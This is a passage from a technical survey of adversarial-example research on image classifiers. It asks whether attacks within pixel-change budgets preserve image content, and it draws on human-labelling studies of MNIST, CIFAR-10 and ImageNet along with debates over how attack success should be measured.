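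The illustrations of the elastic-net attack are less convincing than they look because the digits shown come from a weaker setting. At that setting, the attack succeeded only 39.9% of the time, and its changes to the images had an average L1 norm of 19.2. To reach its 99.6% success rate, the attack changed the digits about three times as much.

### Same distances, one readable digit

In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) looked at the worst pictures instead of typical ones. They trained a digit classifier on a mixture of ordinary digits and digits attacked by PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. PGD at the same budget succeeded against this classifier on only 7% of test digits, while the elastic-net attack succeeded on 100%.

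They then sorted the results by SSIM similarity score. The elastic-net digits with the lowest scores were unrecognisable. In one case they compared two altered versions of the same handwritten 3.

| | Elastic-net attack | Attack constrained by SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | 9 | 8 |
| L1 norm | 10.95 | 10.88 |
| L2 norm | 2.69 | 2.67 |
| L-infinity norm | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| SSIM | 0.39 | 0.58 |
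| Legibility, as Hameed and György judged it | nearly destroyed | easily read as a 3 |

No sensible limit on any of the three norms would accept one of these pictures and reject the other. The fooling rate and the attack success rate count both, while the label-preserving definition counts only the second, which people can still label.

The second picture came from Hameed and György's own attack, which replaces the norm penalties with a requirement that SSIM stay high. One version starts from the original picture. The other, used for this 3, starts from the elastic-net result and improves it. The first version succeeded on almost 100% of digits and the second on 100%, and no digit from either had an SSIM below 0.5. On the digits that the elastic-net attack had ruined most, the first version produced pictures that fooled the classifier and that Hameed and György could easily read.

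The unreadable digits cast doubt on the elastic-net attack's 100% success rate, but the classifier is still vulnerable. Hameed and György consider an SSIM of at least 0.8 good quality. Even if only pictures that meet this threshold count, the elastic-net attack and both of their own attacks succeed on more than 80% of digits. By that standard, at most about a fifth of the elastic-net successes could be unreadable. An evaluation based only on PGD would have put the attack success rate at 7%.

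### The same exclusion on colour photographs

Hameed and György tested three defended networks on CIFAR-10. "Madry" was trained on attacked pictures by the standard method, "Free" on attacked pictures by a method that needs less computation, and "Feature" on pictures altered to disturb the network's internal features. They ran PGD for 20 steps with each of two loss functions. The table gives each network's accuracy under whichever loss lowered it more.

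| Defence | Unaltered | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.25% | 45.86% | 28.68% | 19.69% | 14.46% |
| Free | 86.05% | 47.04% | 27.52% | 15.63% | 8.39% |
| Feature | 89.98% | 59.63% | 54.53% | 50.62% | 47.01% |

At 20/255, the Free network's accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing. Hameed and György looked at the pictures with the lowest SSIM at that budget and found that many had been destroyed or turned into something else. Attacks on the Free network had turned photographs of an aeroplane and a deer into pictures of animals such as a frog, a dog and a bird. Hameed and György conclude that the low accuracy at large budgets doesn't represent the networks' true robustness. If a picture now shows a frog and the network labels it "frog", that correct label is scored as an error in the table.

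PGD normally returns the picture from its last step, even if an earlier step had already fooled the network with less damage. They instead kept the successful picture with the highest SSIM from all 20 steps. When they required an SSIM of at least 0.8, choosing this way raised the success rate by about 6 to 11 percentage points over ordinary PGD. At 0.7, which they judged by eye to be enough to keep the class recognisable, the success rate was almost the same as with no requirement.

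Excluding the bad pictures therefore hardly changed the measured robustness. For most pictures, PGD could fool the network without destroying the content, but it kept altering them after they fooled it. A low accuracy at 20/255 may be nearly correct even though many of the pictures used to measure it are not valid evidence for it.

Tests of the elastic-net attack and the paper's own SSIM attacks on 1,000 pictures gave a similar result. Against the Feature network, 4.5% of the successful elastic-net pictures had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 0.65% for the SSIM attack. Excluding these pictures lowers the success rates by at most 4.5 and 0.65 percentage points, respectively. The lowest-scoring elastic-net pictures were again nearly destroyed, while the SSIM attack's worst were still recognisable. With no minimum SSIM, both versions of the SSIM attack fooled all three networks on every picture.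 With a minimum of 0.9, the SSIM attack's success rate against the Feature network was still about 20 percentage points higher than the elastic-net attack's.

Hameed and György judged recognisability themselves from the pictures they inspected, and didn't test other viewers. Their 0.7 cut-off also doesn't work for digits, since the readable 3 scored only 0.58. The margins are wide enough that all the defences would probably still fail with a moderately different cut-off, but the exact share of destroyed pictures is much less certain.

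On the validity view, the digit classifier is wrong to label the readable 3 as an 8, because anyone can still read the digit. A defender of fixed budgets could object that these attacks exceeded the limit, since the classifier was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 and the readable 3 contains a change of 0.99. The validity view doesn't count errors on static against a classifier, but it does count errors on readable images whose changes exceed a pixel budget.

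## The view that the attacker's purpose decides

Some security researchers doubt that a single rule, such as a pixel budget or a test of recognisability, can fit every attack, because people attack classifiers for different reasons. On this view, a destroyed image is a success if it achieves the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to post a banned picture needs viewers to recognise it, so ruining it defeats the purpose, but someone who wants a camera to miss an object may be content with a ruined image.

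Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the fullest case for this view in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They define adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", with no limit on the size or visibility of the change. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) use the same definition in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, which tests whether perturbations can mislead people given only a brief glimpse. They argue that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, or had to be inputs on which a model disagrees with people, nobody could make one that fools a person. They still needed a right answer for each picture, so they kept their perturbations small and assumed that the true class stayed the same. They admit that the true class is hard to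 determine once a picture no longer shows a real object.

### What attackers have to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that people can't detect | none that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
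| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks genuine to people | a disguise that gets past both face recognition and guards |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a certain content or function | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate who streams a boxing match has to get past software that looks for copies. His viewers will accept odd cropping or a recording filmed off a television, which are very large changes in any norm, as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, in which case the attack has no perturbation norm or fooling rate, because there is no original to subtract and no earlier label to compare.

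Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps attackers, who may go unnoticed for longer or find it easier to deny the attack. But if an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one. More than fifty papers on defences nevertheless assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen input and can only make changes with a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and a real case may have turned up since they wrote in 2018.

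They also tested an attacker whose only constraint is to keep the content. They took a digit classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel value and altered only the background, leaving the strokes and the pixels next to them alone. The classifier got every digit wrong. Drawing a single line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the network. They did not test whether people could still read the digits, though the background attack left the strokes intact. These changes were so large in every norm that any limit loose enough to allow them would also allow changing the image into a different digit.

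### When a ruined picture serves the attacker

A harasser may want to post a compromising photograph of someone on a site that automatically filters such pictures. Any change made to get the photograph past the filter must leave the victim clearly visible. Turning it into static gets it past the filter but doesn't help the harasser, and letting static through is not a filtering error. For this attacker, the right measure is the share of pictures that pass the filter and that people still recognise.

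A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets, by contrast, is better off if people can't read the plate either. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people can review traffic photographs, so a plate that only software misreads would just prompt a review. The driver would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the plate in any photograph, or a retractable cover. The recognisability test throws out the unreadable image he wants.

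Researchers often motivate work on adversarial images with an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and fools the classifier every time.

These attacks succeed, but like the grey square they reveal little about the classifier, because no classifier can read a sign inside a bag. Gilmer and colleagues ask for threat models in which no practical attack always works, and a threat model that allows covering the sign fails that condition. The rest of the system has to handle these attacks, since wind also blows signs over and a car has to cope when one is missing. An attacker can therefore succeed by destroying an image even when the classifier makes no error, so anyone reporting an evaluation has to state whether it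 measures the attacker's success or the classifier's errors.

The purpose-based view is weakest when there is no attacker. Nobody gains if a network labels an arctic fox "radio", and much of the work on DeepFool and universal perturbations uses pictures like this. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning, not to security. The purpose is then the researcher's own, and if she wants to know whether a network misclassifies foxes, the recognisability test still applies.

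### Confident labels on pictures that show nothing

Some attackers want people to be unable to recognise the input. Gilmer and colleagues describe experiments with voice commands that listeners can't understand but that devices obey. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues are a visual counterpart. In their hypothetical example, someone holds up white noise to a security camera that relies on face recognition, and bystanders don't realise that an attack is under way. The model's fault here is answering when it should decline to.

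Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023), in *Fooling Examples*, turn this into a definition by letting people answer "unrecognisable". They call an input a fooling example if that is the right answer but the classifier still gives it a label. By this definition, a photograph that DeepFool has reduced to static is a fooling example, and so is any other static that a classifier labels. In a harder test, they started from noise or an all-white or all-black picture and changed no value by more than 32/255. They steered four ImageNet networks to a label chosen in advance, with a success rate of nearly 100%.

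Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack on a photograph. His attack makes a large change that keeps the label, so it looks for an altered picture x′ that satisfies

D(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y

Here D is the distance from the original, ε_l is a minimum size for the change, and y is the original label. The attack follows the network's gradient to make the original label more likely, until the picture is unrecognisable. In a test on handwritten digits with ε = 0.9 on the 0–1 scale, about 75% of the labels were unchanged after one step and more than 99% after five.

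A perfect attack of this kind has a fooling rate of zero, because no label changes. Accuracy under attack is 100%, so the model would appear perfectly robust on a benchmark. Borji illustrates the danger with a driver who sees a green traffic light from a distance and slows down when rain obscures it. If an attacker keeps a self-driving car's confidence in "green" high, the car may drive through a light that has turned red.

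In 2022 Borji assumed that people would fail on these pictures. Borji (2026), in a follow-up also called *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with five people, who could choose a class or "cannot tell".

| L2 norm of the change | Network keeps the right label | People choose the right label | People answer "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 7% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 11% |
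| 8 | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 78% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 83% |

A perturbation of norm 16, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 74/255. The last row is based on only 12 answers, one of them right, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop from 85% to below 10% is too large to be an accident of the small sample.

The network's confidence is no evidence that the photograph showed a frog before the attack, because the attack itself pushes the picture towards "frog". The experiments with noise and blank pictures show that a similar push works when there was never a frog. Someone could object that the network is still right, because the photograph did show a frog. Elsayed and colleagues define a mistake by the truth and not by human judgement, so under their definition a network can be right about a picture that people can't recognise. But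 the right label could come from the push alone. A second network, trained separately, still gave the right label for 48.5% of the pictures at the largest change, so some trace of the frog, or of the push towards "frog", did remain.

The obvious remedy is to let the network reject inputs, but it is hard to make it reject the right ones. Rejecting low-confidence answers caught none of Borji's pictures, because the network was almost fully confident in every one. A detector that measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of ordinary pictures caught all of them. When Borji added that distance to the quantity the attack minimizes, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded. Training on ordinary adversarial examples did not help either. A network that kept 45% accuracy under a standard attack was fully vulnerable to the reversed one.

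Nguyen and colleagues tried giving the network an extra class for fooling images. On digits, the evolutionary algorithm still found new pictures that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence after fifteen rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. People had bred these pictures with the same kind of image generator, so the network had apparently learned to detect the generator's style rather than whether a picture shows anything.

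### A contest in which the classifier may abstain

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that uses human labels and lets a classifier answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for each picture. Attackers receive the classifier's full code and may submit any picture, not just a small change to an existing one.

An attack counts only if at least three human judges unanimously say that the picture definitely shows one of the two objects and definitely not the other, and the classifier confidently names the other object. The object shown must also be complete, unobstructed and real, so a toy or a painting doesn't qualify. The judges label the submitted picture, not an original, so a bird redrawn as a bicycle counts as a bicycle.

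The classifier may abstain on every attack without penalty. Brown and colleagues require it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, so that designers can't submit one that always abstains. They don't compute a success rate, because a single confident mistake breaks a defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win the main prize.

An attacker can't win this contest with static, because no judge would call it an unambiguous bird. But a classifier that labels static "bicycle" with full confidence isn't penalized, so the contest doesn't cover fooling images or Borji's reversed attack. It tests whether a classifier makes confident mistakes about clear pictures. Classifiers may abstain on meaningless pictures, but the contest doesn't test whether they do.

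Requiring unanimous judges also excludes borderline pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that attacks on a more resistant network, trained on the contest's pictures, gave pictures of bicycles obvious features of birds. Some judges might hesitate over such a picture, and one hesitation is enough to reject it.

### A named goal and a matching criterion

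Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security benefit to start from a real system and say what its attackers want and can do. A report on destroyed images should therefore name the attacker's goal and count only the results that achieve it.

| Goal | What counts as success | A picture turned to static |
|---|---|---|
| Get a banned picture past a filter | the filter passes it and people still recognise the content | failure |
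| Stop a camera from recording a number plate | neither the software nor a reviewer can read the plate | success |
| Pass a face check that guards are watching | the system accepts the face and the guards see nothing odd | failure |
| Make an unattended system accept noise as a face | the system accepts it | success |
| Show that a classifier misreads clear pictures | people agree on the label and the classifier gives another | not counted |

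In the first section's invented example of ten pictures, the fooling rate is 90%. An attacker who needs a wrong label on a readable picture succeeds on four of the ten, and one who wants any wrong label succeeds on eight. Both counts include a picture that was mislabelled before the attack, so the attacker could have submitted it unaltered. Gilmer and colleagues call submitting an unaltered picture that the classifier already mislabels the test set attack. They note that many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier, because they lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

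The view is easy to abuse if researchers choose the goal after running the attack. Someone whose attack has ruined most of its pictures can always say that the attacker only wanted to blind a camera. Researchers can prevent this by stating the goal beforehand, or by requiring an attack meant to blind a camera to do better than a bag placed over it. Criteria that depend on content are also harder to apply than a norm. Gilmer and colleagues concede that no obvious function can decide whether a change has preserved the content, and that the best automatic measures of similarity rely on neural networks, which are the kind of system being tested.

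## Does a limit on pixel change keep the content?

The fixed-budget view assumes that every picture within the budget still shows what the original showed. Several teams have tested this on human viewers, and their results depend on the data set, the size of the budget and the network the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

### Small norms and similar pictures

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) separate two claims. The first is that a small Lp distance from the original is necessary for a picture to look like it, and the second is that a small distance is sufficient. If the first is false, a limit on distance excludes altered pictures that anybody could still label, and if the second is false, the limit allows pictures whose content has changed or disappeared.

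Two CIFAR-10 examples refute the first claim. A slight rotation and shift makes a network label a dog "cat" and a horse "truck", although the pictures look much the same to people. Each alteration changes at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values, has an L2 norm of at least 15.8 and moves some value by at least 0.87 on the 0–1 scale. Both alterations exceed every commonly used limit on pixel change.

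To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each study used a different norm: L2, L-infinity or L0, which counts the changed pixels. Each participant saw 25 pictures that were all unaltered, all altered to fool a network, or all altered to fool both the network and people, and chose one of ten labels for each picture. The changes in the two altered sets had equal or nearly equal norms. The table gives the average accuracy.

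| Size of the change | Pictures | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns differ because of where the changes fall, not how large they are. A team member edited the misleading digits by hand. For the photographs, the team ran similar gradient attacks twice, steering one run towards a high SSIM score and the other towards a low one. Hameed and György's two altered 3s show the same effect. The changes to them have almost the same norms, but one digit is legible and the other is nearly destroyed.

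Participants' confidence suggests that the misleading digits and photographs failed in different ways. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence averaged 4.19 on the misleading digits, close to their rating for unaltered digits, so most of these digits had probably turned into other digits. On the misleading photographs, their confidence fell to about 3, from 4.3 or more on unaltered ones. Many of those photographs were probably hard to recognize as anything.

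Sharif and colleagues caution that earlier attacks may still have produced imperceptible changes. Their misleading pictures show what a limit permits, but an ordinary attack may never produce them. Their limits for photographs are also loose. The L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 that RobustBench allows on CIFAR-10, and the L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times RobustBench's 8/255. They concede that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits.

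At these loose limits, though, a picture can lose its content even when nobody is trying to mislead people. With an L-infinity norm of 0.1, accuracy fell from 91% to 79% on pictures the team had deliberately kept similar to the originals.

### A digit that changes inside the budget

A classifier that resists every change up to ε must keep its answer for every picture within that distance. If people's answer changes within the same distance, the classifier's constancy becomes an error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built an attack to find such pictures. They call them invariance-based adversarial examples, and define them by three conditions:

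- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget
- f(x′) = f(x), so the classifier's answer stays the same
- c(x′) ≠ c(x), so people's label changes, and they can still give the picture some label

The last condition excludes destroyed images from the definition. The definition covers the other kind of invalid example, a picture that now looks like something else. Either kind disproves the assumption that a picture keeps its label if it stays within the limit on pixel change.

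For an L-infinity budget, the attack on a handwritten digit works as follows:

1. Take training digits with a different label. For a 1, these are always 4s or 7s.
2. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and shear and resize them, which gives many variants that should keep their own label.
3. Choose the variant closest to the original digit.
4. Move each pixel of the original towards that variant, by no more than ε.

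The attack uses no classifier, so the same pictures can test any network. Tramèr and colleagues used it to make 100 altered digits for each limit on pixel change. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed only if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit chose the same new label.

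| L-infinity budget | Label changed, automatic attack | Label changed, digits altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. A version of the attack that limits the number of changed pixels was more effective than the automatic L-infinity attack. It changed the label of 55 of 100 digits by altering about 25 of the 784 pixels.

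Contrast probably explains much of the jump from 26% to 88%. At a limit of 0.3, an attacker can dim a white stroke only to 0.7, which is still much brighter than a new stroke on the black background, at most 0.3. At 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, which are much harder to tell apart. A person who chooses which strokes to dim can do far more damage than random noise under the same limit.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared networks' answers with the new human labels, using only digits that people had relabelled. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these digits. A network trained against projected gradient descent at the same budget agreed on none, though its 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 is excellent by the usual measure. The Binary-ABS defence, with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled digits at that budget.

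Even a correct mathematical proof of robustness doesn't solve the problem, because it concerns the original labels, and people no longer agree with many of those labels once the images are altered. One network is certified to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any attack within a pixel-change limit of 0.4. On all 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, including those that people had not relabelled, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time.

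No single budget suits every picture, because each picture has its own limit. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns picture x into another class in people's eyes. Training a network to resist changes larger than ε\*(x) teaches it to give some wrong answers. A network trained only up to ε\*(x) may still fail on larger changes that keep the content, such as a slight rotation. In the experiments, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. Even a network trained with a budget of 0.1 was more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended one.

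Tramèr and colleagues also ask whether a better distance than a norm could avoid the conflict. They call a distance aligned with people if every picture is closer to all pictures that share its label than to any picture with a different label. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, a programmer could store one example of each class and correctly label any new picture by its nearest example. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could create an aligned distance by setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if their labels match and 1 if they don't.

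This rules out a distance that, for every picture, correctly separates changes that keep the content from changes that destroy it. A cautious budget is still possible, because it only has to stay below ε\*(x) for nearly all the pictures in a test set. The budgets in these experiments were not cautious, since a change of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255.

For photographs, the paper gives examples but no human study. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Random perturbations of the same norms left both animals easy to see. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that any collection of photographs with small objects has this weakness, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change. RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 prevents this, since an attacker can't hide a bird by moving each pixel value at most 4 steps.

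### The usual CIFAR-10 budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on a standard benchmark in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the network that led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in April 2026. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the researchers asked people to label those.

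Three members of the research team labelled the attacked and unaltered versions of every picture, 5,258 pictures each. They worked at home or in the office over several days, without a time limit, and rated their confidence in each label as low or higher. The team added GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can describe pictures, as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

The researchers called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with higher confidence. They required this because a rater who can't make out the object may still guess right.

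| Result under attack at 8/255 | Pictures | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network gives the original label | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network is wrong, picture is valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network is wrong, picture is invalid | 727 | 7.3% |

By this rule, more than a quarter of the network's errors are on pictures that no longer fit their label. Bartoldson and colleagues sort these pictures into two kinds. They call a picture "deceptive" if most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because it seems to show an object of another class. This describes 39% of the pictures, or about 284. The other roughly 440, about 4% of the test set, are "ambiguous" and show no clear object. These are the closest thing in the study to destroyed images.

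The paper also estimates that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked pictures correctly, and it describes about 10% as invalid. This 10% is the raters' average error, which is higher than the 7.3% because some raters missed pictures that others got right. The estimate assumes that people would label all 7,371 other pictures correctly, which nobody tested. On the 2,629 pictures the raters saw, the estimate implies an average accuracy of about 64%. GPT-4 got 44% of them right.

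Part of that error has nothing to do with the attack. The raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones, so they must have mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the unaltered versions too. Those mistakes account for 3 or 4 of the roughly 9.5 percentage points of error. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the selection favours difficult ones because it includes about 630 that the network got wrong before any attack. The validity rule uses only the answers on attacked pictures, so a photograph that was already unreadable also counts as invalid. The attack itself therefore probably ruined less than 7.3% of the pictures.

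Still, the attack made the pictures harder to read. Every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21% at the pixel-change limit that most researchers treat as safe.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar ceiling by a different route. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial training data and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of error, under attack. For training pictures of perfect quality it reads

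loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms shrink to zero and the loss approaches E, which they estimated at 0.48. A second fitted rule, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, turns this into about 90%. So even unlimited computing power would leave networks trained this way at about the accuracy that the researchers estimate for people.

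The match is striking but tentative. Their best network reached less than 74% under AutoAttack, so the prediction extends far beyond the data. Another version of their formula gives an E of 0.52, or about 87% after the same conversion. The formula also covers only one way of training, and a better one could have a different ceiling. Invalid pictures would explain why the loss can't reach zero, but the formula alone doesn't show that they are the reason.

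The researchers suggest leaving the invalid pictures out of the leaderboard scores. Doing so raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. One list of exclusions may not suit every network, because AutoAttack computes new perturbations for each one. A picture ruined in an attack on this network may stay recognizable in an attack on another.

The study is small, and its raters knew its purpose. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge its size and have put some of the pictures in an online quiz so that others can add labels. But even a much lower count of invalid pictures would matter when comparing the best networks. The top two differ by only 61 pictures under the strongest known attack on each. If several hundred errors are on pictures without a clear right answer, that gap is weak evidence of which network is better.

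### Perturbations from robust and ordinary networks

The 2,629 pictures came from an attack on an unusually robust network, which probably raised the number of invalid ones. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with patterns that mean nothing to people. A network trained on attacked pictures has learned to ignore most of these patterns, so the attacker has to alter features that people also rely on, such as outlines and textures.

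Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations made using an ordinary ResNet-50 with perturbations made using versions of it trained on attacked pictures. They perturbed ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal, with L2 budgets of up to 30. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine animals.

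With perturbations at an L2 budget of 30 from a network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original label. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and random ones of this size don't affect them much either. A benchmark that checks only the L2 norm would treat all these pictures alike.

Participants had to choose an animal, so the 90% may include both pictures that had turned into another animal and pictures that nobody could recognise. A second experiment suggests that many had turned into another animal. When Gaziv and colleagues steered the perturbation towards a particular animal, participants chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target animal, within the same limit on pixel change, had no such effect.

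The result changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain it. But the budget was large. An L2 norm of 30, spread evenly, changes each value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by about 20/255. RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of at most about 6, a fifth as large. People also needed a perturbation about twice as large as a separately trained robust network did before their answers changed as often. So at some perturbation sizes such a network fails and people mostly don't, and a well-chosen budget would be in that range.

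An attacker who uses many ordinary networks at once can also affect people, though less. Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations with ten ImageNet networks, each with an added first layer that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision. They let each pixel value change by up to 32/255, eight times the RobustBench budget. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then flashing patterns that interrupted their perception, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

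To check that the perturbations did more than add noise, the researchers also showed participants control pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. Participants made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered or control pictures, although the difference from the controls was weak for spiders and snakes. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones, and 22 did worse on the attacked pictures than on the controls.

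Elsayed and colleagues write that people with unlimited time generally still see the original object in these pictures. They base this mainly on looking at the pictures, not on a full test with viewers, but it suggests that a pixel change of up to 32/255 needn't destroy a large photograph. The experiment also shows that a glimpse is a poor test of whether content survives, because people can misread a picture in a fraction of a second and then correct themselves.

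Perturbations with the same pixel budget can have very different effects. In this transfer attack, the perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that weren't used to compute them, while flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the predictions. Pictures changed within the same budget can also look different. In an illustration with one cat photograph, a perturbation of 32/255 computed on ten networks made the cat look like a dog, and the resemblance faded as the researchers used fewer networks. The cat already looked somewhat like a dog, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

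### Budgets that mix both kinds of picture

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, sort perturbations by whether they change the human label, which they call the prediction of an "oracle". Perturbations that keep it are oracle-invariant, and those that change it are oracle-sensitive. From the appearance of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, they divide L-infinity budgets into three ranges:

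- At 8/255, the change is imperceptible and every picture keeps its label.
- At 16/255, some pictures look unchanged and others look partly like another class.
- At 32/255, the change is obvious and often alters the label, so they see no practical value in resisting it.

The mixed range causes trouble in training. In one example, an attack at 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but the standard method still trains the network to answer "frog". When Addepalli and colleagues raised the standard method's training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 81.1% to 64.9%. Three other methods lost between 5 and 9 percentage points. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the losses to the conflicting labels. Suggala and colleagues make the same objection on theoretical grounds.

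One training method aims to make a network keep its answer if the human label stays the same, change its answer if the label changes, and give any answer if people can't label the picture. Checking every picture by hand during training would be impractical, so the method uses attacks expected to either change the human label or preserve it. Gradient attacks on a robust network tend to change what the picture shows, while attacks without gradients, such as the Square Attack, tend to leave it recognisable.

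The choice of attack affects the measured robustness considerably. The table gives accuracy at 16/255 for networks trained at 8/255 by four published methods.

| Training method | Under a gradient attack | Under the Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| TRADES | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| AWP | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| FAT | 15.2% | 25.1% |

Addepalli and colleagues use the Square Attack to measure robustness at this size because they say its pictures keep their labels. But the gap of 9 to 11 percentage points may arise because the gradient attack turns frogs into deer, or because it finds weaknesses that the Square Attack misses. Carlini and colleagues would suspect the second, since they blame most false claims of robustness on weak attacks. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because both attacks stay within the same budget and nobody has labelled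 the pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid pictures also conflict with the claim that 8/255 is always safe. The network they attacked scores 73.71% under attack at 8/255, while the networks in the table score only about 50%. Attacks on the weaker networks can often succeed with changes that people ignore. As networks become more robust, attacks within the same limit may yield more pictures that people can't label either, so a limit that was adequate in 2022 may not stay adequate.

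### What human labels could decide

On present evidence, whether a limit on pixel change keeps the content depends on the size of the limit. Limits of 0.4 on handwritten digits and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 don't keep it. A limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 keeps it for most pictures, including most of those that fool the strongest network. For ordinary networks, the risk of losing the content at 8/255 seems small because their perturbations barely affect people even at larger limits, though Gaziv and colleagues showed this on photographs much larger than those in CIFAR-10.

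People could settle the rest by labelling the benchmark's own pictures at each budget. A useful collection would contain the same CIFAR-10 test pictures attacked at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32/255 on both an ordinary and a robust network, along with unaltered copies and copies with random noise of the same size. The unaltered copies would show how many pictures were unreadable to begin with. Comparing the noisy copies with the attacked ones would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the change and how much from its arrangement.

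If people labelled the attacked pictures at 8/255 about as well as the unaltered ones, whichever network the attacker used, the fixed-budget view would be right for that benchmark. If the share of unreadable pictures rose with the network's robustness, a single budget could still work for weak networks but would understate the robustness of the strongest ones. Human labels at 16/255 would also show how much of the gap between the gradient attack and the Square Attack comes from pictures that have changed class.

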